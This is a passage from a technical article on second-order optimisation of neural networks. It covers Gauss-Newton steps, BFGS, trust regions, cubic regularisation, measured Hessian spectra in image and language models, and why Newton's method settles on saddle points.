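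This example also contradicts a common claim about networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* states that H and G coincide for these networks wherever H exists, because the units have no curvature, and Kohler and colleagues extend the claim to linear units. The two-weight network has only linear units, but its output ab is curved because it multiplies weights from two layers. The claim holds for each layer's own block of the matrix, because the output is piecewise linear in one layer's weights when the other layers' weights are fixed.

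### A correct direction with an unsafe length

G has no inverse at the test point because one of its eigenvalues is zero, so we use the pseudoinverse, which gives the shortest solution of Gd = −g. This step moves each weight by 0.099/0.02 = 4.95, to 5.05, and the loss rises from 0.490 to 300. Damping of μ = 0.1 raises the curvature from 0.02 to 0.12, so each weight moves only to 0.925 and the loss falls to 0.010.

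The overshoot comes from treating the network as linear. Dropping the network's curvature is the same as replacing f with its tangent, which at the test point is 0.01 + 0.1(dₐ + d_b), where dₐ and d_b are the changes in the two weights. To raise this linear prediction to 1, the weights must move by 4.95 each, but the real network then outputs 5.05², or 25.5. On the line a = b, the undamped step is

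a → ½(a + 1/a),

an ancient method for computing square roots, here the square root of 1. After the first jump, the weights go to 2.62, 1.50, 1.08 and 1.003. The step gets longer as the start gets closer to the saddle, because the output becomes less sensitive to the weights.

The damping μ or a line search therefore has to control the step length, as the learning rate otherwise would. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) found that their Gauss-Newton runs on language models needed a line search to converge stably, even though every exact Gauss-Newton step points downhill on the batch that defines it.

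Researchers disagree about whether the discarded negative curvature is worth keeping. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* argues that it is unreliable over long distances, because a loss that is bounded below cannot keep curving downward forever and the signs in the dropped term can change often as the weights move. Positive terms from different examples also cannot cancel each other in G, which makes G easier to estimate from part of the data. Kohler and colleagues reply that escaping a saddle requires following negative curvature, which can also be useful elsewhere. They also give an example in which G has a condition number of about 49 million and |H| has one of 1.03.

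### BFGS

BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, builds a positive-definite curvature estimate from gradients alone. Let s be the last step and y the change in the gradient over that step. Rowan describes the update as the smallest change to the previous estimate B that satisfies the secant condition, B_new s = y, with "smallest" measured in a suitable matrix norm. In its standard form,

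B_new = B − (Bs)(Bs)ᵀ/(sᵀBs) + yyᵀ/(sᵀy).

If B is positive definite and sᵀy > 0, then B_new is positive definite too. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first two terms together give zero curvature along s and positive curvature in every direction not parallel to s. The last term adds positive curvature along s and never reduces the curvature in any other direction.

The condition sᵀy > 0 means that the slope along the step has increased, so the average curvature along it is positive. A short step in a region of negative curvature violates this condition. For example, when both weights go from 0.1 to 0.2, each component of the gradient goes from −0.099 to −0.192, so sᵀy is −0.019 and no positive-definite matrix can satisfy the secant condition. Programs either skip the update or use a line search that continues until the slope is sufficiently less steep than at the start. If the slope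 must fall to 90% of its starting size, both weights have to go from 0.1 to about 0.95, which is beyond the region of negative curvature.

BFGS steps go downhill by construction, and a line search sets their length. Like the Gauss-Newton matrix, the matrix BFGS uses in place of the Hessian contains no information about which directions curve downward.

### Trust regions

A trust-region method minimises the quadratic model inside a ball around the current weights:

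minimise gᵀd + ½dᵀHd subject to ‖d‖ ≤ r.

A trust-region method restricts the step to a ball around the current point. The quadratic model always has a minimum within that ball, even if it is unbounded below outside it. One conceptual advantage over line search is that the method limits the step's length before choosing its direction, so a smaller radius can change the direction as well as shorten the step.

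The solution has an exact description, which *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems* (2015) calls surprising because the problem may not be convex. A step d of length at most r is a solution exactly when there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that

- (H + μI)d = −g
- H + μI is positive semidefinite, so μ ≥ −λmin
- μ = 0 or ‖d‖ = r.

These conditions are sufficient because adding ½μ‖d‖² makes the model convex, and the first condition then identifies its minimum. Any other step p in the ball satisfies

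m(p) ≥ m(d) + ½μ(‖d‖² − ‖p‖²) ≥ m(d),

where m is the quadratic model. The last inequality holds because either μ is zero or d is already as long as the ball allows.

The solution is thus a damped Newton step, and the radius r determines the damping μ. Raising μ shortens the step d, so a program can start at the larger of 0 and −λmin, the lower limit given in *trlib* (2016), and raise μ until d has length r. If H is positive definite and the full Newton step fits inside the ball, μ is zero and the method takes that step unchanged. Kohler and colleagues point out that Levenberg-Marquardt methods never take the full Newton step, because their damping is always positive.

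### How the radius adapts

After solving for d, the method compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall:

ρ = [L(θ) − L(θ + d)] / [m(0) − m(d)].

The predicted fall is never negative, so this ratio does not have the weakness it had with an undamped uphill step. In the version in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the method rejects the step and divides the radius by four if the ratio is below a lower threshold. It doubles the radius, up to a maximum, if the ratio is above an upper threshold and the step reached the boundary. Otherwise the radius stays the same.

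With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.75 and a starting radius of 2, a run from the test point begins like this.

| Radius | Each weight after the proposed step | Loss there | Ratio ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.836 | −0.16 | reject, radius to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.91 | accept, radius to 1 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.060 | 0.36 | accept, keep radius |

The accepted step from 0.1 corresponds to μ = 1.25. The user still supplies a starting radius and thresholds, but the method corrects a bad radius during the run. Near a minimum with positive curvature, the quadratic model becomes accurate, the radius stops limiting the step, and the method takes full Newton steps.

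The ball depends on units in the same way as the matrix μI. Kohler and colleagues replace the ball with an ellipsoid, whose axes come from the running average of squared gradients in RMSProp, an optimizer related to Adam. The ellipsoid allows longer steps along weights that have had small gradients.

### Following negative curvature

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so gradient descent, Newton's method and saddle-free Newton all stay where they are, but a trust-region method moves away. At the saddle of the two-weight network, the curvature along (1, 1) is −1, so the quadratic model is lowest at the two points on the trust region's boundary along that direction. With r = 1, a step to either point lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125.

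This is an instance of the hard case, in which the gradient has no component along the eigenvectors of λmin. Every step with μ above −λmin may then be shorter than r. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) shows that μ must then equal −λmin. This gives H + μI a zero eigenvalue, so the method can add any multiple of the corresponding eigenvector to the step, and it adds enough to reach the boundary.

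The point (2, 2), where the eigenvalue −3 along (1, −1) has no effect on the Newton step, is a less extreme example. A trust-region method with r = 1 uses μ = 3, which moves the weights 0.61 toward the origin. It then moves them 0.80 sideways. The weights end at about (2.13, 1.01) or its mirror image, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.66. The sideways move helps because making the weights unequal lowers their product.

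Finding the exact solution can take as many Hessian-vector products as there are weights. For large problems, the alternative is truncated conjugate gradients, also called the Steihaug-Toint method. It starts at d = 0 and runs ordinary conjugate gradients on the model. If a search direction p has pᵀHp ≤ 0, the method follows p to the boundary and stops. If the next step would leave the ball, it stops where that step crosses the boundary. Otherwise, it stops inside the ball once the solution is accurate enough. At the test point, the first search direction has negative curvature, so one Hessian-vector product is enough to find the exact step.

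The method can find negative curvature only within the space its search directions span. On the line a = −b, the gradient and all its products with H lie along (1, −1), so conjugate gradients started at zero never finds the downward direction (1, 1). Dragomir and colleagues instead start the solver from a random vector, typically with a length of about 10⁻⁶. Near a saddle, conjugate gradients amplifies this displacement along the downward directions. Near a minimum, it removes the displacement while solving for the step, so the weights can still converge. The proof assumes isolated critical points with invertible Hessians, which excludes networks whose minima form a curve, such as ab = 1.

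### Cubic regularisation

Cubic regularisation replaces the radius with a penalty that grows as the cube of the step's length. The step minimises

gᵀd + ½dᵀHd + (M/6)‖d‖³.

If the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant M, the quadratic model's error for a step d is at most (M/6)‖d‖³. Adding this bound to the quadratic model gives a cubic model that is never lower than the true loss and equals it at d = 0. A full step to the cubic model's minimum therefore cannot increase the loss, so no trial steps are needed.

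Tsingalis, Kotropoulos and Briat (2026), in *AdaCubic*, give the condition for the solution in a closely related problem. With a fixed M, it becomes

(H + ½M‖d‖I)d = −g,

where the matrix in brackets must be positive semidefinite. This is damping again, with μ = ½M‖d‖, so longer steps get more damping. At the test point, M = 4 gives μ = 1.20 and moves each weight to 0.525, where the loss is 0.262. The actual curvature changes more slowly than M = 4 allows on this stretch, so the guarantee holds. M = 0.1 is far too low: the weights jump to 13.9, and the loss rises to about 19,000.

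At a saddle point, where g = 0, the condition gives a step of length 2|λmin|/M along the most negative eigenvector. Substituting this length into the cubic model shows that the loss falls by at least

(2/3)|λmin|³/M².

Negative curvature thus guarantees progress without any gradient. The guarantee weakens quickly, though, since curvature one-tenth as strong gives a thousandth of the decrease.

The constant M now controls the step length in place of the learning rate, and for neural networks nobody knows its value in advance. Adaptive cubic regularisation adjusts M by comparing predicted and actual decreases in the loss, much as a trust-region method adjusts its radius. *Non-Convex Self-Concordant Functions* (2025) calls the method's worst-case bound a major milestone. Under this bound, for losses with Lipschitz Hessians, the number of steps needed to bring the gradient's length below ε grows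 as ε^(−3/2). Kohler and colleagues give ε⁻² for gradient descent and the standard trust-region method. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the factor is 10⁶ for cubic regularisation and 10⁸ for the other two, ignoring constants and the extra computation each cubic step requires.

AdaCubic obtains the weight of the cubic term by limiting ‖d‖³ and adjusting that limit, which makes the link to trust regions explicit. To handle large networks, Tsingalis and colleagues estimate only the Hessian's diagonal, using products of H with random vectors. At the test point, using the exact diagonal with M = 4 would move each weight to 0.285 instead of the full method's 0.525. The step is downhill and safe, but shorter because the diagonal omits the negative curvature that the full method follows.

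## How much negative curvature do real networks have, and how far does the quadratic model hold?

The repairs differ mainly in how they treat negative and near-zero eigenvalues, so their usefulness depends on how common these eigenvalues are in real networks. Measured Hessians typically have a few large positive eigenvalues, a great many close to zero, and some negative ones. The negative ones are usually much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive one, although results for language models conflict once Adam's preconditioner has rescaled the Hessian.

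### Estimating a spectrum from Hessian-vector products

The Lanczos method, which saddle-free Newton uses to build its subspace, can also estimate the Hessian's whole spectrum if it starts from a random vector. It uses m Hessian-vector products to compute m approximate eigenvalues, each with a weight that estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues near it. Together, these values and weights form a rough histogram of the spectrum.

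*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m Hessian-vector products resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m². Ten products therefore resolve eigenvalues down to about 1% of the largest, and 1,200 resolve some that are over a million times smaller than the largest. Negative eigenvalues reduce the resolution, because the method has to find both ends of the spectrum before it can resolve the middle. Storing the 1,200 vectors for a model with 150 million weights took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs.

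Computing the Hessian on a minibatch saves computation but biases the smallest eigenvalue downward. Suppose one batch has a diagonal Hessian with entries 1 and −1, and another has one with entries −1 and 1. Each has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average is the zero matrix, which has no negative curvature. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, ran the Lanczos method on ten minibatches at the same checkpoint of a language model. The top eigenvectors largely agreed across batches, but the bottom ones were nearly orthogonal, so most of the negative curvature found in each batch was specific to that batch.

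To estimate λmin for the whole dataset, Cai and colleagues repeatedly multiply a vector by I − s(H + μI), where s is a small step size and H is computed on a fresh minibatch each time. The batch-specific parts of H average out, and the vector grows if λmin + μ is negative. They try different values of μ to find where the growth stops, which happens at μ = −λmin.

### Negative eigenvalues and the height of the loss

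In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues tested a prediction from statistical physics. The theory predicts that, for random Gaussian functions of many variables, the share of negative eigenvalues at a critical point rises with the function's value there. Critical points far above the global minimum would therefore almost always be saddle points, and local minima would be almost as low as the global one.

The test used small networks and images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. For MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran Newton's method 200 times to search for critical points. Half the searches started near weights from earlier training runs, and half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data, then used Newton's method to find a critical point near each. On both datasets,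 the share of negative eigenvalues rose with the training error along a narrow curve. The eigenvalues did not follow the semicircular distribution the theory predicts, and many lay at zero, which Pascanu and colleagues took as a sign that plateaus surround the saddle points.

The sample may not represent all critical points. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) explains that a survey needs both a method that finds critical points and starting points that give an unbiased sample. Newton's method tends to find critical points near where it starts. Some searches may also have stalled at the gradient-flat points that Frye and colleagues describe, where the loss still has a slope.

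Away from critical points, negative curvature also tends to shrink as the loss falls. In a network of 6,220 weights trained on 500 MNIST images, *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss. This agrees with the decomposition of the Hessian, in which all negative curvature comes from the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops, and that term vanishes as the network fits its data.

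*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tracked the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues, λmax and λmin, in models whose loss stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly. In a typical case, λmax was about 2.8 and λmin about −0.005 on the plateau. During the drop, λmax rose to between 30 and 80. After convergence, the estimate of λmin was about +0.0001. Weak negative curvature could still be present, because the curvature along any direction a search finds is at least λmin, so the estimate may be higher than the true value.

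Measurements in a small subspace give only a lower bound on the number of negative eigenvalues of the full Hessian, which can have some even when the subspace has none. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) measured the Hessian of a language model in a 24-dimensional subspace during fine-tuning. With a balanced selection of training data, the subspace had no negative eigenvalues by the middle of training. With two other selections, it still had an average of 3 and 4.3 at the end.

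### The mass of eigenvalues near zero

One explanation for the near-zero eigenvalues is a shortage of data. In a network with one output, each training example adds at most one nonzero eigenvalue to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so if there are more weights than examples, the remaining eigenvalues must be zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, objects that the cluster near zero persists when examples far outnumber weights, and attributes it to symmetry instead. A slightly modified network or dataset can have a Hessian with exact symmetries, which force many eigenvalues to be equal or zero. Undoing the modification breaks the symmetries and spreads these eigenvalues into clusters.

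In Arjevani's analysis of a classifier with k classes, one group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 separate large ones. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) found a comparable number of large eigenvalues, nine, in an image classifier. The largest was about 62,000 times the size of the eigenvalues in the main cluster. Ten Lanczos steps were enough to find all nine, but estimating the full distribution took 90.

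*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) counted negative eigenvalues in networks that each store one image or three-dimensional shape. It counted an eigenvalue as negative only if it was below −λmax/1000, to exclude the cluster near zero. Late in training with Adam, the share of negative eigenvalues ranged from 0% to 92% across six networks. These figures are hard to reconcile with the condition numbers reported beside them. For three networks with shares of 9%, 19% and 67%, λmax is between 1,600 and 54,000 times |λmin|. If λmin is the most negative eigenvalue, as the definition suggests, no eigenvalue in these networks is below the cutoff and the shares should be zero.

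### The best step along each eigenvector

Newton's method multiplies the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by 1/λ, so the size of the eigenvalue λ matters as well as its sign. Alain and colleagues tested this scaling in 2019 on LeNet, a small image network with 3.3 million weights, trained on MNIST. At several stages of training, they computed the eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. They moved the weights by −αgᵢ along one eigenvector at a time, where gᵢ is the gradient's component in that direction, and searched for the α that lowered the loss most.

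The best step size α was close to 1/λᵢ for positive eigenvalues, but for negative ones it was unrelated to either 1/λᵢ or 1/|λᵢ|, the step size that saddle-free Newton uses. A two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how this can happen. On the line a = b, the curvature along the gradient is 3a² − 1, while the α that reaches the minimum at a = 1 in one step is 1/(a + a²).

| Start, a = b | Curvature λ | 1/\|λ\| | Best α |
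|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 1.03 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1.1 | 2.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

In the first three rows, 1/|λ| rises while the best α falls. The slope and curvature of an upward-curving parabola determine where its minimum is. But if the loss curves downward at the start, the minimum lies beyond the point where the curvature changes sign, and the starting curvature doesn't determine how far away that is.

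The quadratic model also failed at smaller steps along directions of negative curvature. At an early point in training, Alain and colleagues compared the model with the true loss along the eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues, using α for the step size. Along the most positive direction, the model overestimated the change in loss for large steps but was acceptable up to α = 1. Along the most negative, it broke down beyond about α = 0.05 in either direction. A parabola fitted to the true loss over a wider range always had a higher curvature than the Hessian gave, and the difference was greatest for negative eigenvalues.

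Negative curvature also changed faster than positive curvature during training. The curvature along the top eigenvector from one step stayed high at later steps, whereas the curvature along the bottom eigenvector from step 2,500 was positive at many other steps. An optimiser that averages Hessians over many steps to reduce noise can therefore track the steep positive directions, but its information about the negative ones soon becomes outdated.

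Even so, the negative directions offered the largest reductions in loss per direction, though the positive directions offered more in total because there were far more of them. As training went on, the possible reduction shrank along the positive directions and stayed about the same along the negative ones, which suggests that the optimiser, RMSProp, made little use of the negative directions. The comparison leaves out more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues, all of them close to zero, and covers only one network and dataset.

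### Negative eigenvalues in language models

Cai and colleagues measured the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues, λmax and λmin, at more than 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They trained the models with AdamW and rescaled the Hessian with AdamW's preconditioner to measure the curvature its steps encounter. After warm-up, when the learning rate has finished its initial rise, λmin was typically negative, with a magnitude less than a tenth of λmax.

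Even this much negative curvature makes the quadratic model useless for predicting a long run of gradient descent. If |λmin| is a tenth of λmax and η = 1/λmax, a displacement along the eigenvector for λmin grows by 10% per step in the model, which compounds to about a hundredfold in 49 steps. A smaller η only delays the divergence. Actual training remains stable because the true loss, unlike the model, does not keep curving downward. Cai and colleagues damp the Hessian with μ = −λmin to study positive curvature separately.

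Meterez and colleagues got a different result for a language model with 150 million weights, trained with Adam on 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used 1,200 Lanczos steps and computed each Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens. Both the raw Hessian and the one rescaled by Adam's preconditioner had negative eigenvalues. In the raw Hessian, the largest eigenvalues matched those of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative ones. In the rescaled Hessian, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones after training with a batch size of 64, and significantly larger with a batch size of 1,024.

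The eigenvectors of these large negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first layer of each feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate. The gradients for such a neuron's weights are nearly always zero, so Adam's running average of the squared gradients falls close to zero. Dividing by the square root of that average then greatly magnifies any remaining curvature, whether positive or negative.

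This hypothesis might also explain the disagreement with Cai and colleagues. Their search for λmin starts from the optimiser's momentum, an average of recent gradients, which would have almost no component along the weights of an inactive neuron. The search could end before that component grew large enough to detect. The two studies also used different settings for AdamW and Adam, including weight decay, which adds positive curvature in Cai and colleagues' measurements.

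Rescaling the weights can change the size of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues but not their number, and it leaves the full Newton step unchanged. The large negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian therefore matter mainly for methods that add damping or a trust region in the rescaled coordinates.

The largest model measured so far is OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev report extremely large negative eigenvalues for it, measured on 64-token passages from Wikipedia. Their estimate uses only ten Lanczos iterations, so it represents about 120 billion eigenvalues with ten values and, by the rule of thumb above, can't resolve eigenvalues smaller than about 1% of the largest.

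Granziol and Juarev used ε = 10⁻⁴ in their finite-difference formula for the large model. In their tests on a model with 160 million weights, clear outliers appeared only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so this value is at the edge of the range that worked. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The training data are also unknown, and the loss on Wikipedia passages is not the loss that OpenAI minimised. They call the plot "only indicative".

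### A test of the quadratic model during training

Meterez and colleagues also tested how long a local approximation of the loss can replace the true loss in training. They saved their language model after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they trained on the approximation for another 10% of the token budget, keeping Adam's state and the learning-rate schedule unchanged. They then evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss and compared them with the weights from the original run.

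The first simplified loss replaces the network with its linear approximation at the checkpoint but keeps cross-entropy. The second also replaces cross-entropy with a quadratic. The second loss's curvature matrix is the Gauss-Newton matrix, not the Hessian, so it has no negative curvature. This loss's success therefore doesn't show whether a quadratic model built from the Hessian would work.

The table shows how long each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the full token budget. The maximum possible value is 10.

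| Batch size | Simplified loss | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tangent network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | tangent network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | tangent network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

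Early in training, both the quadratic model and the tangent network became inaccurate almost immediately. Late in training, the quadratic model stayed accurate for most of the window, which covers about 290 steps at a batch size of 1,024 and about 290,000 at a batch size of 1. The tangent network usually stayed accurate for longer, so part of the quadratic model's error comes from the changing curvature of cross-entropy, which also makes Newton's method overshoot in logistic regression.

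The good results also depended on decaying the learning rate during training. With a constant learning rate, the simplified losses tracked the original run very poorly, which Meterez and colleagues tentatively link to training at the edge of stability.

Even the best results in the table show only that the quadratic is accurate along the path Adam takes in many small steps. A full Newton step goes straight to the quadratic's stationary point, which may lie much farther away, so these results do not justify taking one.

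### Dividing the gradient by this spectrum

Meterez and colleagues also estimated gᵢ²/λᵢ for the positive eigenvalues at the end of training, after rescaling with Adam's preconditioner. These ratios indicate where a Newton step would go. Half their sum is the fall in loss that the quadratic model predicts for a full step along those eigenvectors. With the eigenvalues ranked from largest to smallest, the ratio fell slowly, in proportion to i^(−β), where i is the rank. In the part of the tail they could resolve, β was 0.1 to 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.3 to 0.6 for the Hessian.

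When β is below 1, most of the sum comes from the small eigenvalues. If β were 0.15 throughout the spectrum, the largest 1% of the eigenvalues would account for only about 2% of the predicted fall in loss. The rest would come from directions with little curvature, where the estimates are least reliable.

The step is also longest in those directions. Its component along eigenvector i has length |gᵢ|/λᵢ, which equals the square root of gᵢ²/λᵢ divided by the square root of λᵢ. In the tail of the Gauss-Newton spectrum, λᵢ fell roughly as i^(−0.96), so with β = 0.15 this length grows by a factor of about 6.5 each time i increases a hundredfold. A full step would consist mainly of long moves along nearly flat directions. Small errors in λᵢ would greatly change the lengths of these moves, and in the Hessian, an error larger than λᵢ could also reverse them.

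The plateau in *Marginals Before Conditionals* has curvatures of 2.8 and −0.005 along two eigenvectors. If the gradient components along them are equal, a Newton step moves the weights 560 times as far uphill along the second as downhill along the first. Considering only these two directions, the step points uphill whenever the second gradient component is more than about 1/24 of the first. Saddle-free Newton would reverse the uphill move but keep its length, 200 times the gradient component. In Alain and colleagues' line searches, a length chosen this way had no relation to the best length.

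## What happened when networks were trained with the exact Hessian?

Without safeguards, Newton's method with the exact Hessian has failed on small networks because the weights either diverged or settled on a saddle point. The successful runs either corrected the signs of the negative eigenvalues or both adapted the damping and rejected steps that raised the loss.

### Runs that end with an output of zero

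Rowan began with the two-weight loss on which exact Newton was no more likely to end at a minimum than at another kind of critical point. The weights are two angles that specify a point on the surface of a slightly elliptical torus, and the loss is the squared distance from that point to the centre. Of the eight critical points, the two minima lie 0.65 from the centre, the four saddle points 0.78 or 1.35, and the two maxima 1.62. Rowan plotted 15 trajectories for BFGS and saddle-free Newton, all of which ended at a minimum.

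The first neural network had one input, two hidden layers of ten tanh units and an output without a bias, for a total of 140 weights. It was trained to fit 2 sin(4πx) for x between 0 and 1, using the squared error on 100 evenly spaced points. Rowan used a learning rate of η = 0.05 and damping of μ = 0.05. In nine of ten runs, the trained network output zero for every x, which gives a loss of 1, compared with 0 for a perfect fit. Adam fitted the target accurately with the same network, so the network was large enough for the task.

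Rowan then tried three variations, all with η = 0.05.

| Network and task | Damping μ | Runs that ended at zero output |
|---|---|---|
| tanh units, fit 2 sin(4πx) | 0.05 | 9 of 10 |
| sine units, same target | 0.1 | 4 of 5 |
| tanh units with Fourier features, same target | 0.1 | about half |
| sine units, solve a differential equation | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |

Fourier features replace the input x with sines and cosines of x at random frequencies, which makes rapidly varying targets easier to fit. Most of the remaining runs with these features did not converge at all. The last row is for a physics-informed network, which learns a function u(x) by minimising the error in an equation that u should satisfy, in this case u″ + 100 sin(4πx) = 0 with u = 0 at both ends. On a similar equation in two dimensions, Newton's method again ended at zero, while Adam brought the loss close to zero.

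### Why the zero output is a saddle point

The output of each of these networks is a weighted sum of features,

f(x) = Σ wₖhₖ(x),

where the hₖ are the outputs of the last hidden layer and the wₖ are the output weights. The features depend on the inner weights ψ. For a target y(x) and the loss ½∫(f − y)² dx, the derivatives are

- for an output weight, ∫(f − y)hₖ dx
- for an inner weight, ∫(f − y) Σ wₖ(∂hₖ/∂ψ) dx.

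If all the output weights are zero, f is zero and so is the derivative of the loss with respect to every inner weight. The derivative for output weight k becomes −∫yhₖ dx, which is zero if the feature hₖ is orthogonal to the target y. A constant is orthogonal to sin(4πx) on this interval because the positive and negative parts of the sine cancel. In the tanh run that Rowan shows, nine of the ten features had become constant, and the tenth resembled sin(πx) plus a constant, which is also orthogonal to the target. For the differential equation, the second derivatives of the features must instead be orthogonal to the forcing term.

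The second derivatives show what kind of critical point this is. Between two output weights the Hessian entry is ∫hⱼhₖ dx, and between two inner weights it is zero. Between output weight k and inner weight ℓ it is −Bₖℓ, where

Bₖℓ = ∫ y (∂hₖ/∂ψℓ) dx.

Now change the output weights by εp and the inner weights by q. The quadratic form dᵀHd is then

ε²∫(Σ pₖhₖ)² dx − 2ε pᵀBq.

Unless B is zero, some p and q make pᵀBq positive. The expression is then negative for small positive ε and positive for negative ε, so the point is a saddle. Changing only the inner weights leaves the output at zero, and changing only the output weights cannot lower the loss. The loss falls only if the features start to resemble the target while their output weights grow with the right sign. The smallest example is the saddle at a = b = 0 in the two-weight network, where a is the feature and b is its output weight.

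Because the block for the 130 inner weights is zero, the Hessian at this point has at most ten positive and ten negative eigenvalues, so at least 120 of the 140 are exactly zero. This matches Rowan's plot, in which most eigenvalues lie near zero and the rest split about evenly between positive and negative.

Rowan never saw a network run end at a maximum but did not rule it out. As a rough argument that saddles are more common, Rowan drew 100,000 random symmetric 140 × 140 matrices and found none whose eigenvalues all had the same sign. For the fitting problems, a more direct argument is that the curvature along output weight k is ∫hₖ² dx at every point, so the loss can have a maximum only where all the features are zero everywhere.

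### Why the small learning rate and the damping did not help

Near a saddle, an undamped Newton step with a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies every component of the weights' displacement from the saddle by 0.95. The weights still converge to the saddle, but they take 90 steps to get 100 times closer. In the two-weight network, more starting points also led to the saddle when the learning rate was smaller.

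Damping changes the factor to 1 − ηλ/(λ + μ). With η = μ = 0.05, it has the following values.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | approaches the saddle |
| −0.01 | 1.0125 | moves away, a hundredfold in about 370 steps |
| −1 | 0.947 | approaches the saddle, a hundredfold in about 85 steps |

Even with damping, Newton's method still moves the weights toward a critical point along every direction with curvature below about −0.051. Along directions with weaker negative curvature, damping makes the weights move away, but slowly, so a run may stop before it escapes. Rowan ended the tanh runs once the gradient's length fell below 10⁻⁵, and a displacement of 0.001 from the critical point along a direction with curvature −0.01 adds a gradient component of only 10⁻⁵.

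Rowan added damping because many eigenvalues were close to zero throughout training, which made the undamped steps too long. The μ values of 0.05 and 0.1 limited the steps along flat directions, but they were too small to make strongly negative eigenvalues positive. Only with a larger μ would the weights have moved away from the saddle in every downward direction.

### The comparison of 2014

Dauphin and colleagues tested a damped version of the exact Newton method on neural networks in 2014, though Rowan later described exact Newton methods for neural networks as unexplored. They used small networks and the same shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as in their survey of critical points so that they could compute every Hessian exactly. They compared damped Newton, saddle-free Newton and minibatch stochastic gradient descent.

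The MNIST networks that Pascanu and colleagues trained had one hidden layer of 5, 25 or 50 units. The largest had about 5,600 weights, so its Hessian had about 31 million entries. Both Newton methods used the full training set. At every step they tried six damping values, from 1 down to 10⁻⁵, and kept the best. Gradient descent used momentum and the best of about 80 random settings. Its best learning rate fell from 0.074 for 5 units to 0.015 for 50. The Newton methods used a learning rate of 1 for all three sizes, although the search over damping values also adjusted the length of their steps.

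With 5 units, gradient descent, damped Newton and saddle-free Newton reached similar training errors. With 50, saddle-free Newton reached a considerably lower error than the other two. Gradient descent and damped Newton also stopped with a fairly large negative Hessian eigenvalue, which Pascanu and colleagues interpreted as a sign that both had stalled near a saddle point. Under saddle-free Newton, the most negative eigenvalue shrank considerably in magnitude.

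The comparison has two weaknesses. The training curves are plotted against passes through the data, so they don't show the computation needed to form and invert a Hessian at every step. The largest damping value tested was 1, so wherever the Hessian had an eigenvalue below −1, none of the tested values could make the damped Hessian positive definite.

For larger networks, Dauphin and colleagues used the Krylov version of saddle-free Newton. They first trained the seven-layer autoencoder on full-size MNIST images by gradient descent, until its mean squared error stalled at 1.0. Saddle-free Newton then lowered the error to 0.57. The previous best was 0.69, from Hessian-free optimisation, which applies conjugate gradients to the Gauss-Newton matrix. A recurrent network with 120 hidden units, trained to predict text one character at a time, also stalled under gradient descent and improved after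 they switched to saddle-free Newton. Continuing that run with a damped, truncated Newton method brought little improvement.

### What became of saddle-free Newton

Despite these results, saddle-free Newton did not become a standard training method. Arjovsky left training experiments with the low-memory version to later work. In 2023, Oldewage and colleagues ran a broader comparison, starting with a regression task on building energy use that was small enough for exact Hessians. They also tried plain Newton's method on this task, but it "diverged rapidly", presumably because the loss was not convex, so they left it out of the comparison.

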